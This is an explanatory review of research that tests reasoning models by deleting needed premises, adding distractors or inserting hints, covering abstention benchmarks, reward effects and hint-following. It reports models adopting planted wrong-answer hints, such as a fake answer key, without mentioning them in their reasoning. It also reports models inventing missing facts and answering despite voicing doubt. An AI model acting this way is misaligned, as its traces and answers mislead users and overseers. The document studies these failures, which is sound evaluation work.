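# Testing reasoning models by removing conditions, adding irrelevant details or supplying hints

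## How a question is edited and what is compared

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. Researchers call these steps its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning, starts up high and ends up ground, and stays dry until it drowns. The model without reasoning immediately answers "a sugar cube" and then interprets each line to fit that answer. The reasoning model works through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. The extra steps require more computation every time someone uses the model, but they help it solve harder problems.

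A correct answer reveals little about how the model reached it, because the model may have worked the problem out or may have met a near-identical one in training. Researchers can learn more by editing the question and seeing what changes. The edit is called a perturbation, and the original is called the clean question. Researchers give both versions to the same model under the same settings, then compare the two answers and the two traces. Since the rest of the wording stays the same, any difference comes either from the edit or from chance variation between runs. In *Lie to Me*, for example, Young (2026) ran each model once on every clean question and used that run as the baseline for six different edits.

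Editing the question is a different technique from editing the trace, which means inserting an error into the model's own reasoning steps and letting the model continue. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) makes the same distinction.

### One question and four edits

GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, includes one in which James runs three 60-metre sprints, 3 times a week. The task is to find how many metres he runs in a week. He runs 3 × 3 = 9 sprints, so the answer is 9 × 60 = 540 metres.

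| Version | Change to the question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Clean question | None | 540 metres |
| Missing-premise question | Delete the 60 metres | Abstention |
| Distractor | Add: "His sister's sprints are 80 metres." | 540 metres |
| Guiding hint | Add: "Count the weekly sprints first." | 540 metres |
| Answer hint | Add: "A professor thinks the answer is 180." | 540 metres |

Without the 60 metres, a reader still knows that James runs nine sprints a week but not how far he runs. The right response is to abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer, for instance by pointing out that the sprint length is missing or by asking for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) removed much more, deleting everything before the question itself, which here would leave only a request for James's weekly total.

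The sister's 80 metres is a distractor, a piece of added information meant to have no bearing on the answer. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) points out that most word problems contain only the information needed to solve them. A solver that finds a use for every number will therefore often get those problems right, but the same habit produces an error when a distractor is present. The wrong answer can indicate what the solver did. An answer of 720 suggests that it used the sister's 80 metres instead of James's 60, and 1,260 suggests that it added the two distances. *DAGGER* (2026), a study of word problems in Bangla, has a category for distractors like this one, with numbers about the same kind of object but a different person or context. Another of its categories tests how models handle cancelled or hypothetical events,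 such as a fourth session that James plans and then calls off.

Distractors also vary widely in size, and adding one sentence is a very different test from filling most of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) filled up to 90% of the window with encyclopedia pages, financial statements and news articles.

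A guiding hint suggests a method or supplies an intermediate result, but does not state the final answer. For example, "Count the weekly sprints first" suggests a method, while "James runs 9 sprints a week" supplies an intermediate result. *H²R* (2026) studies the second type by giving models the answers to sub-questions that lead up to the main one. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), the prompts for writing hints include the model's failed reasoning and the correct answer, with an instruction not to reveal the correct option or number. Hints that follow this rule leave the model varying amounts of work. A model told that James runs 9 sprints of 60 metres, for example, only has to multiply the two numbers.

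An answer hint points to a particular final answer, right or wrong. The professor's answer of 180 is wrong but plausible, because James runs 180 metres on each of his three days. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a sentence of this form to multiple-choice questions, naming one of the options, and then replaced the professor with the user's friend or dog. They chose the options regardless of whether they were correct. Young always hinted at a wrong option, and presented the hint as an expert's opinion, a claim that the model itself had picked this option in an earlier conversation, or a fake answer key in the question's metadata.

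In practice, a single edit can fall into more than one category. Chatziveroglou and colleagues have a category of edits that add related but inessential detail. In their example, Claire eats a three-egg omelette every morning, and the edited version describes her as a fitness enthusiast who likes a breakfast rich in protein. That description is a distractor, but the edited version ends by advising the solver to consider her daily consumption and the number of weeks, which is a guiding hint. If a model's score changes on such a question, the two additions may have had opposite effects.

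### What a fall in accuracy means

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of a set of unedited questions and 60% of the edited versions. If the edit added irrelevant details, the correct answers have not changed, so the drop means that the model now gets some problems wrong that it could solve before the edit.

If the edit removed a needed condition, a score of 60% against the original answers would be worryingly high. A grader who kept 540 as the answer key would give no credit to a model that correctly asked how long the sprints were. The model could match the key only by guessing 60 metres or by recalling the published problem. For this reason, *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which examines the traces models write when a condition is missing, reports accuracy on the clean questions and abstention on the reduced ones.

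For hints, the direction of the change in accuracy also matters. A guiding hint should raise accuracy if it has any effect, so a drop suggests that it hindered the model. A hint that gives a wrong answer can lower accuracy because the model adopts that answer or because the extra sentence disrupts it in some other way. Only the model's specific wrong answer can distinguish these cases. If the hint attributes the answer 180 to a professor, for example, a response of 180 rather than 720 suggests that the model adopted the hint. A hint that gives the correct answer can raise accuracy without improving the model's reasoning, since the model can just copy the answer.

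### When a condition counts as missing

Not every deletion creates a missing-premise question. If the problem also gave James's age, removing the age would change nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore give a formal definition. Let $P = \{P_1, \dots, P_n\}$ be the premises and $Q$ the question, and let $F(P, Q)$ be the set of answers that resolve $Q$ and that follow logically from $P$. Remove one premise $P_i$ and call the remaining set $P'$. The pair $(P', Q)$ is a missing-premise problem if and only if

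$$|F(P, Q)| = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad |F(P', Q)| \neq 1.$$

The full premises entail exactly one answer, but the premises left after the edit do not. James's problem has three premises: he runs three sprints per session, has three sessions per week, and runs 60 metres per sprint. All three are needed to get the answer, 540 metres per week.

The condition "not equal to one" can only be met when there are no entailed answers. $P$ contains every premise in $P'$, so whatever follows from $P'$ also follows from $P$. This makes $F(P', Q)$ a subset of $F(P, Q)$, which has a single member. $F(P', Q)$ therefore has either one member or none, and the definition rules out one.

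Once the 60 metres is deleted, no total in metres follows from what is left. Many totals are compatible with it, such as 450 metres if the sprints are 50 metres long or 900 if they are 100, but a model that replies "900" has added a premise of its own. It still follows that James runs nine times the length of a sprint, so the definition fits this case only if resolving the question requires a number of metres.

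The same logic applies in reverse to distractors, since premises that entail 540 still entail it when another premise is added. But word problems are looser than formal logic because they also rely on an unstated premise that the text mentions everything relevant, so an added detail can change the answer. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a problem about a woman who sells the eggs left over after breakfast and baking. If she also uses two eggs for a hair mask, she has fewer to sell and the answer changes. If she feeds two eggs to her parrot and a neighbour replaces them, the answer stays the same. Only the parrot detail is a distractor, and in less clear cases people can disagree about whether a detail is irrelevant.

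### The basic measures

The simplest measure is the change in accuracy, and there are two common ways to express it. One subtracts: accuracy on the clean questions minus accuracy on the edited ones, in percentage points. The other divides. Li and colleagues define the performance drop rate as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on edited questions}}{\text{accuracy on clean questions}}.$$

Measuring the drop in percentage points or as a share of clean accuracy can change which model ranks higher. A model that falls from 95% to 85% loses 10 points, or about 11% of its clean accuracy. A weaker model that falls from 20% to 15% loses 5 points, or 25%. *Seirênes* (2026) reports the drop for its distractor tests instead of accuracy on the edited questions, on the reasoning that a smaller drop means the added text affected the model less. Accuracy on the edited questions also depends on how good the model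 was to begin with.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how individual questions were affected. If a model gets 80 of 100 clean questions right and 70 of the edited ones, it could have solved anywhere from 50 to 70 in both versions. Li and colleagues therefore also count accurately solved pairs, the share of pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly. Guo and colleagues run each version hundreds of times to estimate the probability of each answer, then compare log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, with and without the hint. If the chance of answering 180 rose from 20% to 50%, the shift would be about 1.39. This comparison can detect a hint's influence even when the model's most common answer stays the same.

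For missing-premise questions, the main measure is the abstention rate, the share of responses in which the model abstains. Definitions of abstention differ. Fan and colleagues require the model to identify the missing premise and then either decline to answer or ask for the information. Kirichenko and colleagues also accept expressions of uncertainty, caveats and partial answers. A reply such as "the length isn't given, but if it's 60 metres he runs 540" would count as abstention under the second definition but not the first. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses the term partial abstention for responses that decline and then guess.

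Whether a model counts as abstaining also depends on which part of its output is graded. Fan and colleagues grade the last two paragraphs of the response, and *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) grades the final response after the trace. Under either rule, a model has not abstained if its trace mentions the missing length but its final answer is 900.

A model could score perfectly on missing-premise questions by abstaining on every question, so Kirichenko and colleagues measure both recall and precision. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. A model that abstains on 60 of 100 missing-premise questions and on 20 of the 100 original, answerable questions has a recall of 60% and a precision of 75%.

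Trace length is the number of tokens in the trace, a token being a word or part of a word. Different studies may not count the same text. Fan and colleagues, for example, count the trace and the final answer together. With some commercial models, researchers cannot see the full trace. According to *Extended thinking*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, the Claude 4 interface returns a summary of the trace, but Anthropic bills for the full trace. Counting the visible words would measure the length of the summary. Anthropic's examples for newer Claude models also print summarized thinking before the answer.

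Two further measures apply to answer hints. The follow rate is how often a model switches to the hinted answer, among questions where it chose a different answer without the hint. Young's influence rate counts the same switches but divides by all hinted runs. The two rates are usually close when the hints are wrong, because a capable model seldom starts on the hinted answer, but they can differ widely when the hints are correct. If a model already gets 80 of 100 questions right, and correct hints bring it to the right answer on 15 of the other 20, its follow rate is 75% and its influence rate is 15%.

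Acknowledgement is a mention of the hint in the reasoning trace, and researchers usually count it only in runs where the hint changed the answer. Suppose James's model switches from 540 to 180. Its trace may multiply 3 by 60 without mentioning a professor. It may mention that a professor said 180 and then do the same multiplication. Or it may reach 540 and then reject it on the grounds that the professor must know better. The first trace doesn't acknowledge the hint and the third clearly does, but whether the second does depends on the criterion. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, distinguishes a standard that counts any mention of the hint from a stricter one that requires the trace to rely on it. He calls the share of runs that meet the chosen standard a faithfulness rate, although faithfulness in the full sense is the degree to which a trace reflects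 what produced the answer, and a mention of the hint is only indirect evidence of that.

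## Removing needed information: do models decline to answer?

When researchers remove a condition needed to answer a question, how often a model abstains depends heavily on how they remove it, because some gaps are obvious at once and others appear only partway through the solution.

### How to make a question unanswerable

Kirichenko and colleagues used the bluntest method, removing all the context and leaving only the final question. They did this to the school problems in GSM8K, the graduate science questions in GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics parts of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and kept the full version of each question for comparison. Models often declined to answer the stripped questions. OpenAI's o1 abstained on about 95% of those from GSM8K, but on only 78% of those from GPQA and 70% of those from MMLU. GPQA and MMLU are multiple choice, so perhaps a list of options makes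 models more likely to answer even when the question makes no sense, but their subject matter also differs from GSM8K's.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, remove far less. They describe a problem as a set of variables, the equations that link them, the values already known and a target. In their smallest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the solver must find how many she has now. The equation is $y = x_0 - x_1$, with $x_1 = 1$ and no value for $x_0$. A problem qualifies if learning one more value would determine the target. For the school-maths part, annotators translated word problems into equations and withheld one needed value. The result still reads like an ordinary word problem with numbers in it, and a solver finds the gap only by working back from the target to a quantity without a value. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that such gaps are easy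 to miss because nothing in the text points to a missing fact, whereas an ambiguous request contains its competing readings.

Problems can also be flawed without missing information. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,129 flawed problems with their originals. The flaws are undefined variables, scenarios that defy real-world logic, invalid mathematical assumptions, misused units and contradictory conditions. Only about 12% of the problems have undefined variables, the type closest to a missing premise, while invalid assumptions and contradictions make up about two-thirds. Ma and colleagues dropped or rewrote any flaws that were too obvious. In one original problem, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two-thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which leaves $800. In the flawed version he donates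 three-quarters instead, which leaves minus $200. No sentence in the flawed version looks wrong by itself, so a solver has to do the sums and then object to the result instead of reporting it.

Whether a model notices missing information also depends on what the question puts in its place. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for Jones's takings but omits the price. When the question begins with the irrelevant fact that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replies that the total can't be determined. When it begins "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplies 14 by 3 and answers 42. This may not be a mistake, since it is defensible to accept a premise introduced by "given that". But it suggests that a model can detect a missing price and still accept the first one supplied.

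### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Only some of these questions lack a condition. Others have no known answer, rely on a false premise, ask for a subjective view, leave the user's intent unclear or concern facts that may have changed since the model's training. The overall averages therefore cover much more than missing conditions. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions that a model declines to answer.

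Qwen2.5 32B had the best average recall, 0.71, followed by GPT-4o at 0.69. Recall ranged from near-perfect on a set of unknowable questions to near zero on MediQ, a medical set from which the researchers had removed all the patient's details. Model size made almost no difference. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had recalls of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models their developers built them from. The models in each pair have the same architecture and original pretraining data.

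| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Both reasoning models answered slightly better but abstained much less. Abstention fell by 0.20 for one model and 0.28 for the other, so the average fall of 24% given in the paper means percentage points. Relative to each model's starting level, the falls are 30% and 39%. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, even though reasoning training targets those subjects, and the models often invented the missing context.

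The researchers then cut off s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and forced it to give a final answer. Accuracy rose with the token budget, but abstention stayed flat on the stripped GSM8K questions and fell on UMWP, a separate collection of unanswerable word problems. The DeepSeek model often finished in under 512 tokens on those two sets, so the limit had little effect there, but on GPQA and MMLU its results followed the same general pattern as s1.1's. Extra reasoning may make a model more likely to answer instead of abstaining. Alternatively, a model cut off at 512 tokens may sometimes abstain because it has not reached an answer yet, in which case the higher abstention recall at low budgets is weak evidence that it detected the missing information.

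As o1's effort setting rose from low to medium to high, its recall on GPQA went from 0.63 to 0.78 to 0.60, while its recall on GSM8K and MMLU barely changed. OpenAI does not reveal what the setting changes inside the system, so these results neither confirm nor refute the pattern in s1.1.

A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, helped both kinds of model. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that tells the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question is underspecified. It raised recall without a significant loss of precision. They still doubt that a prompt can repair what they call a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty, but "inability" seems too strong. *AbstentionOPSD* tested a two-sentence prompt that tells the model to answer if the information allows it and otherwise to abstain.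 With this prompt, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 47.8% to 78.7%, with no false abstentions on answerable ones. A model that could not recognise missing information would not improve that much from such an instruction.

### Newer models, and a result that points the other way

AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison on open models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, using questions from QuestBench and AbstentionBench. The instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining than at answering. The reverse was true of the reasoning versions, which were also worse at abstaining than human volunteers. Part of this reversal may come from the reasoning versions being better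 at answering, so it probably overstates how much their abstention declined. However, the gap appeared even though every model was told in its prompt that information might be missing.

Ma and colleagues found the opposite. On their flawed problems, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 scored 0.815 and 0.891, compared with 0.607 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, scored 0.594. Even the small distilled models beat their relatives. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's output scored 0.630, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.218. The ranking hardly changed when Ma and colleagues counted only problems whose originals the model could solve, so better mathematical ability does not explain the difference.

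Two differences between the benchmarks could account for this. Most of Ma and colleagues' flaws are contradictions or bad assumptions, which a model is more likely to run into if it works through the numbers carefully. When information is missing, a model can supply a plausible value and finish the calculation without running into a contradiction. Ma and colleagues also give credit for identifying the flaw, with half credit for a vague diagnosis, whereas AbstentionBench scores whether the final response commits to an answer. So reasoning training may well help a model find a flaw while also making it less likely to decline. The claim that reasoning models abstain less is best supported for missing information and final answers, and it should not be extended to flawed questions in general.

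No published results appear to repeat AbstentionBench's comparison on the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which withheld the second half of the user's last message in health conversations and gave the rest to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Opus 4.8 had the lowest failure rate on open-ended responses, at 8%. In one failure, GPT-5.5 wrote a three-month plan for postpartum depression without acknowledging that important clinical information might be missing. These results show that some 2026 models still answer when needed information is missing, but the effect of reasoning training is unknown because the test has no matched models without it. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) also tests recent Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models, but it removes the correct option from a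 multiple-choice list and leaves the question answerable.

### Does rewarding correct answers cause the problem?

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training discourages models from abstaining. Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a final answer that matches the known solution and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability $p$ of guessing correctly, its average reward is $p$ for answering and 0 for abstaining, so abstaining is never the better choice. If every training problem has a solution, the model also never meets a case where it should have abstained.

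Tülu 3, a family of openly released models, allows a partial test because its developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate example responses. In the second, it learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and in the third, it is rewarded for answers that a program can check.

| Tülu 3 checkpoint | Recall, 8B model | Recall, 70B model |
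|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| After example responses | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| After preference pairs | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After checkable rewards | 0.51 | 0.66 |

The reward stage lowered recall by only 0.02 and 0.01, compared with 0.20 and 0.28 for the two reasoning models. For the 8B model on questions with underspecified context, the category that includes missing premises, the sharp drop came in the first stage, before any reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example responses included few questions of this kind. The Tülu training data also contained material from one of the benchmark's sources, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

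The reward explanation is also less direct for DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, because their developers trained them to imitate traces from other reasoning models. If rewards caused their poor abstention, the effect came through those traces, which presumably almost always end in an answer. The checkpoint comparison therefore supports a small harmful effect of one reward stage in one model family, but it remains a hypothesis that rewards explain the large falls.

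In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how often four small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, refused unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement finetuning on competition mathematics. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. All four models refused less often after training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the refusal rate on the UMWP dataset fell from 0.30 to 0.08.

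They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. The same model then refused 85% of the UMWP questions. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although all the added training problems were mathematical. The smallest model barely changed with the 10% mixture and needed 30% before it refused reliably.

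This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not by itself eliminate abstention, and that the choice of problems and rewards matters a great deal. But the new mixture included unanswerable problems for the first time and also rewarded models for refusing them, so the result doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward. The grading also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box as a refusal, so a model that wrote "not enough information" would have scored zero. Some of the near-zero refusal rates may reflect that rule.

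Later work found effects in the same direction. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewarded abstention on missing-premise questions and raised the abstention rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 21.1% to 63.6%. But a prompt telling the model to check first for missing information reached 65.8% without training. *AbstentionOPSD* used no reward for correctness. It trained Qwen3-4B to respond without the two-sentence prompt as it already did with it, using a single question about a payphone call with the opening rate left out. Abstention rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, but the gain disappeared when the researchers trained on the same question with the rate restored. These results suggest that much of the failure to abstain comes from a habit of answering, which training or a prompt can change, rather than an inability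 to detect that something is missing. They come from open models with at most 30 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the same holds for the largest commercial systems.

### Asking for the missing fact

If the user could easily supply the missing information, the model's next step after declining is to ask for it. *QuestBench* tests this by giving the model a list of possible questions and asking it to choose one whose answer would make the problem solvable. o1-preview chose correctly 91% of the time on school-maths word problems, 50% on logic puzzles and 42% on planning problems with stacked blocks. The school problems have about 3.5 variables on average, while the logic and planning problems have around 40, so there are far more wrong questions to ask.

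Models that could solve a problem did not always choose the right question to ask when information was missing. When Li, Kim and Wang counted only the logic puzzles whose completed version the model could solve, its accuracy at choosing the question hardly changed. With the same restriction, accuracy on the planning problems improved, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking still reached only 54%.

Another version of the test left out the list of questions, so the model had to solve the problem or say "not sure". Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had picked the right question for 85% of the school problems, but without the list it did worse than random labelling at identifying which of them lacked information. The list is a hint that something may be missing, and without that hint the model tended to answer. On the planning problems it said "not sure" 1.4% of the time, though about 42% of them were underspecified.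 A high score for choosing a question from a list therefore doesn't show that a model would ask one unprompted.

### When declining is the wrong response

A model can also abstain too much. Precision was close to 1 for most models on most of the datasets in AbstentionBench, so few of their abstentions were on answerable questions, but training could lower that precision. The version of Qwen3-8B that *AbstentionOPSD* trained on one example abstained on 85.9% of unanswerable questions and 2.6% of answerable ones. Few of its abstentions would be mistakes in a test where the two kinds are about equally common, but the share would be larger if unanswerable questions were rarer. If only 50 of every 1,000 questions from real users lacked needed information, the model would abstain correctly on about 43 of them and wrongly on about 25 of the other 950, so more than a third of its abstentions would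 be mistakes.

The details of the reward affect this trade-off. Under the scheme that Shi and colleagues used, a needless refusal earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Let $u$ be the probability that a question is unanswerable, and $p$ the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Answering earns $(1-u)p$ on average and refusing earns $u$, so refusing pays whenever

$$u > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

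The threshold is about 47% for an easy problem with $p = 0.9$, but only 9% for a hard one with $p = 0.1$, so giving up on a hard problem can bring a higher expected reward even when the problem is very probably sound. Gu and colleagues subtract 1 for a needless abstention, which raises the threshold to $(1+p)/(2+p)$, never below one half. With that reward, their Qwen model still attempted 99% of the well-defined questions. Their stronger method, which makes the model judge whether a question is answerable before it starts solving, raised abstention to 72.4% but lowered the attempt rate on well-defined questions to 94.7%.

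Even when a question lacks a necessary condition, a flat refusal may not be the most useful response. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) sorts responses into five types: silently inventing the missing fact, stating an assumption, abstaining, giving a conditional answer and asking for the fact. It ranks asking and conditional answers above a generic refusal. If the problem about James omits the length of his sprints, a conditional answer would be that he runs nine times that length. This gives the user all the reasoning the problem allows, and they need only the sprint length to calculate the total.

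A stated assumption works best when one value is much more likely than the others, a mistake would do little harm, and the user can easily see and correct it. Someone who asks how long a 300-kilometre drive takes will probably be happy with an estimate at motorway speed. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, however, a dog owner says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog. Assuming a typical weight could lead to a harmful dose even if the model states the assumption, because a hurried owner may read only the number. Asking for the dog's weight, or explaining how to multiply by it, avoids that risk and is more helpful than "I don't know". The reward that Shi and colleagues used would give credit only for "I don't know" among these responses.

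## What the reasoning contains when a condition is missing

A model that answers a missing-premise question may have overlooked the gap, or noticed it and answered anyway. The final answer looks the same in both cases, but the trace can help tell them apart. In April 2025, Fan and colleagues published a question in which Kyle buys last year's best-selling book for $19.50 and the solver must find its original price, but they had deleted the discount. In the second paragraph of its trace, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the problem gives no discount percentage. It then considered whether the question belonged to a longer series, whether it was a trick, and whether "original price" meant the price before sales tax. After more than thirty paragraphs, it assumed a 25% discount and answered $26. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, asked for the discount rate.

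The published problem specifies 25%, so R1 may have memorized the figure instead of guessing it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found expressions of uncertainty in traces, followed by a definite answer. Fan and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens and what else the traces contain.

### Four sets of unsolvable questions

They made 990 questions by three methods: generating formulas, swapping questions between problems, and deleting a premise.

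| Set | Questions | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 50 | Generate expressions with at least one undefined variable | The value of ln(a + b) |
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | 300 | Attach the question from one problem to the text of another | Paco eats some of his cookies. How many pencils does she have? |
| GSM8K | 582 | Delete one number from problems that have two or three | Kyle's book without the discount |
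| MATH (competition problems) | 58 | Choose problems by hand and delete one premise | How many of 360 students take physics, with one fact missing |

Only the GSM8K and MATH questions have clean counterparts. The swapped questions are closer to nonsense than to problems with a missing condition, and even R1 abstained on 84.3% of them, compared with 16.5% of the GSM8K set and 3.8% of the MATH set. Fan and colleagues expected an undefined variable to be immediately apparent, yet R1 abstained on only 6% of the formulas. Another reasoning model, s1.1, treated the letters in γ + Ξ as Greek numerals and answered 63.

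People checked the GSM8K and MATH questions to remove any that were still solvable, but missed some. *AbstentionOPSD* uses the same data and reprints several examples. In one, a triangle has an angle twice the smallest and another three times the smallest. The angles must be 30, 60 and 90 degrees, so the largest is 90. In another, someone adds a bag of 53 coins to seven others, shares all the coins equally among the eight bags and has more than 200 in total. The smallest multiple of eight above 200 is 208, so the person had at least 155 coins before. A model that answers these questions correctly is counted as failing to abstain. *AbstentionOPSD* found that training on either question did not teach a model to abstain and suggests this is because the questions are intricate, but a simpler explanation is that both can be solved as written.

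### How much longer the responses become

Fan and colleagues gave the questions to seven reasoning models and five other models, all from 2024 or early 2025, without any warning that information might be missing. These are the results on the GSM8K set for seven of the twelve models. The lengths include the final answer.

| Model | Tokens, clean | Tokens, missing premise | Ratio | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
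| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 1.0 | 46.9% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 148 | 131 | 0.9 | 53.8% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 449 | 762 | 1.7 | 40.0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B (reasoning) | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5% |

This table omits the other two reasoning models, s1.1 and QwQ-32B, because their published clean lengths look wrong, which makes their growth in length unreliable. Both models average exactly 1,896 tokens on GSM8K and 5,037 on MATH. The identical lengths are almost certainly a copying error, because the models' clean GSM8K responses differ in their average number of steps, 29 for s1.1 and 39 for QwQ. The s1.1 figure for GSM8K is more doubtful, since the paper's text gives about 1,800 tokens for QwQ.

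The MATH results also need care because they seem to cover only 52 of the 58 questions. Every abstention rate for that set is a multiple of 1/52, and the version of the data in *AbstentionOPSD* contains 52 unsolvable MATH questions. Each question therefore changes a model's score by almost two percentage points.

Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models write much more when a premise is missing and are worse at abstaining. Every reasoning model with usable figures clearly wrote more, while the models without reasoning training wrote about as much as before or less. The conclusion about abstention is less general, because OpenAI's o1 abstained more than GPT-4o on all four sets. On GSM8K, o1 abstained more than any of the five models without reasoning training, even though its responses more than doubled in length. A model that responds at length to an unsolvable question may therefore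 still abstain, and a developer could fix either problem without fixing the other.

### What fills the extra text

Fan and colleagues counted words in the models' responses that often mark a change of direction or a guess. Longer responses contain more of almost any word, so it helps to divide R1's counts by its average response length.

| Word | Count, clean | Count, missing premise | Per 1,000 tokens, clean | Per 1,000 tokens, missing premise |
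|---|---|---|---|---|
| perhaps, maybe, might | 4.3 | 44.7 | 3.5 | 13.8 |
| alternatively | 1.7 | 16.9 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| but | 7.3 | 49.4 | 6.0 | 15.2 |
| wait | 3.5 | 14.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| check | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

When a premise was missing, R1 used words that signal guesses and alternatives almost four times as often relative to length, "wait" about 50% more often, and "check" less often. So it seems to have used the extra text mostly to propose ways to fill the gap, as it did with Kyle's book, rather than to verify its work. These counts are only a rough guide, since "might" can introduce either a guess about the discount or a remark that the question may be incomplete. GPT-4o almost never used these words apart from "but", and it took fewer steps when a premise was missing (4.7 instead of 6.2).

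The evidence that the steps repeat each other is weaker. Fan and colleagues split s1.1's responses at blank lines and converted each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between all pairs of steps averaged 0.45 on clean questions and 0.50 on missing-premise questions, and its variance was about ten times lower on missing-premise questions. They interpret this as a sign that the model was stuck revisiting the same ideas.

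However, the comparison includes only responses with more than 50 steps. Responses from s1.1 averaged 29 steps on clean questions and 80 on missing-premise questions, so the clean responses included from that model are unusually long. The variance is also hard to interpret because each value is an average over responses, and averages over fewer responses fluctuate more. If few clean responses exceeded 50 steps, their variance would be higher even if the models repeated themselves equally often on both kinds of question. The difference of 0.05 in average similarity is compatible with more repetition on missing-premise questions but isn't strong evidence of it.

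### How early the doubt appears

Fan and colleagues then used GPT-4o to check each trace, step by step, for the first expression of doubt that the question could be solved. On the GSM8K set, 95.5% of R1's traces expressed doubt, first at step 2.01 on average. The figures were 100% and step 1.61 for s1.1, 99.6% and step 1.77 for QwQ, and 83.3% and step 3.90 for the distilled Qwen model. R1 abstained on only 16.5% of these questions, so it expressed doubt without abstaining on at least 79% of them.

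These rates depend heavily on the judge, which checked each paragraph for doubt about an unspecified condition without access to the question. Fan and colleagues found its verdicts unstable and ran it three times. Longer traces are also more likely to contain a step that the judge wrongly flags. R1's traces had 54 steps on average, and a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of steps would wrongly flag at least one step in 94% of traces of that length.

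Random mistakes would not explain why the doubt appears so early, though. At a 5% error rate, the first false alarm would come at about step 16 on average, not step 2. A more serious possibility is that reasoning models routinely start by interpreting the question and checking whether it has left something out. Fan and colleagues ran the judge only on missing-premise questions, so their results don't show how often it would find early doubt on clean ones. If it found such doubt in 60% of R1's clean traces, then in an even mix of clean and missing-premise questions, only 61% of the traces with doubt would come from missing-premise questions.

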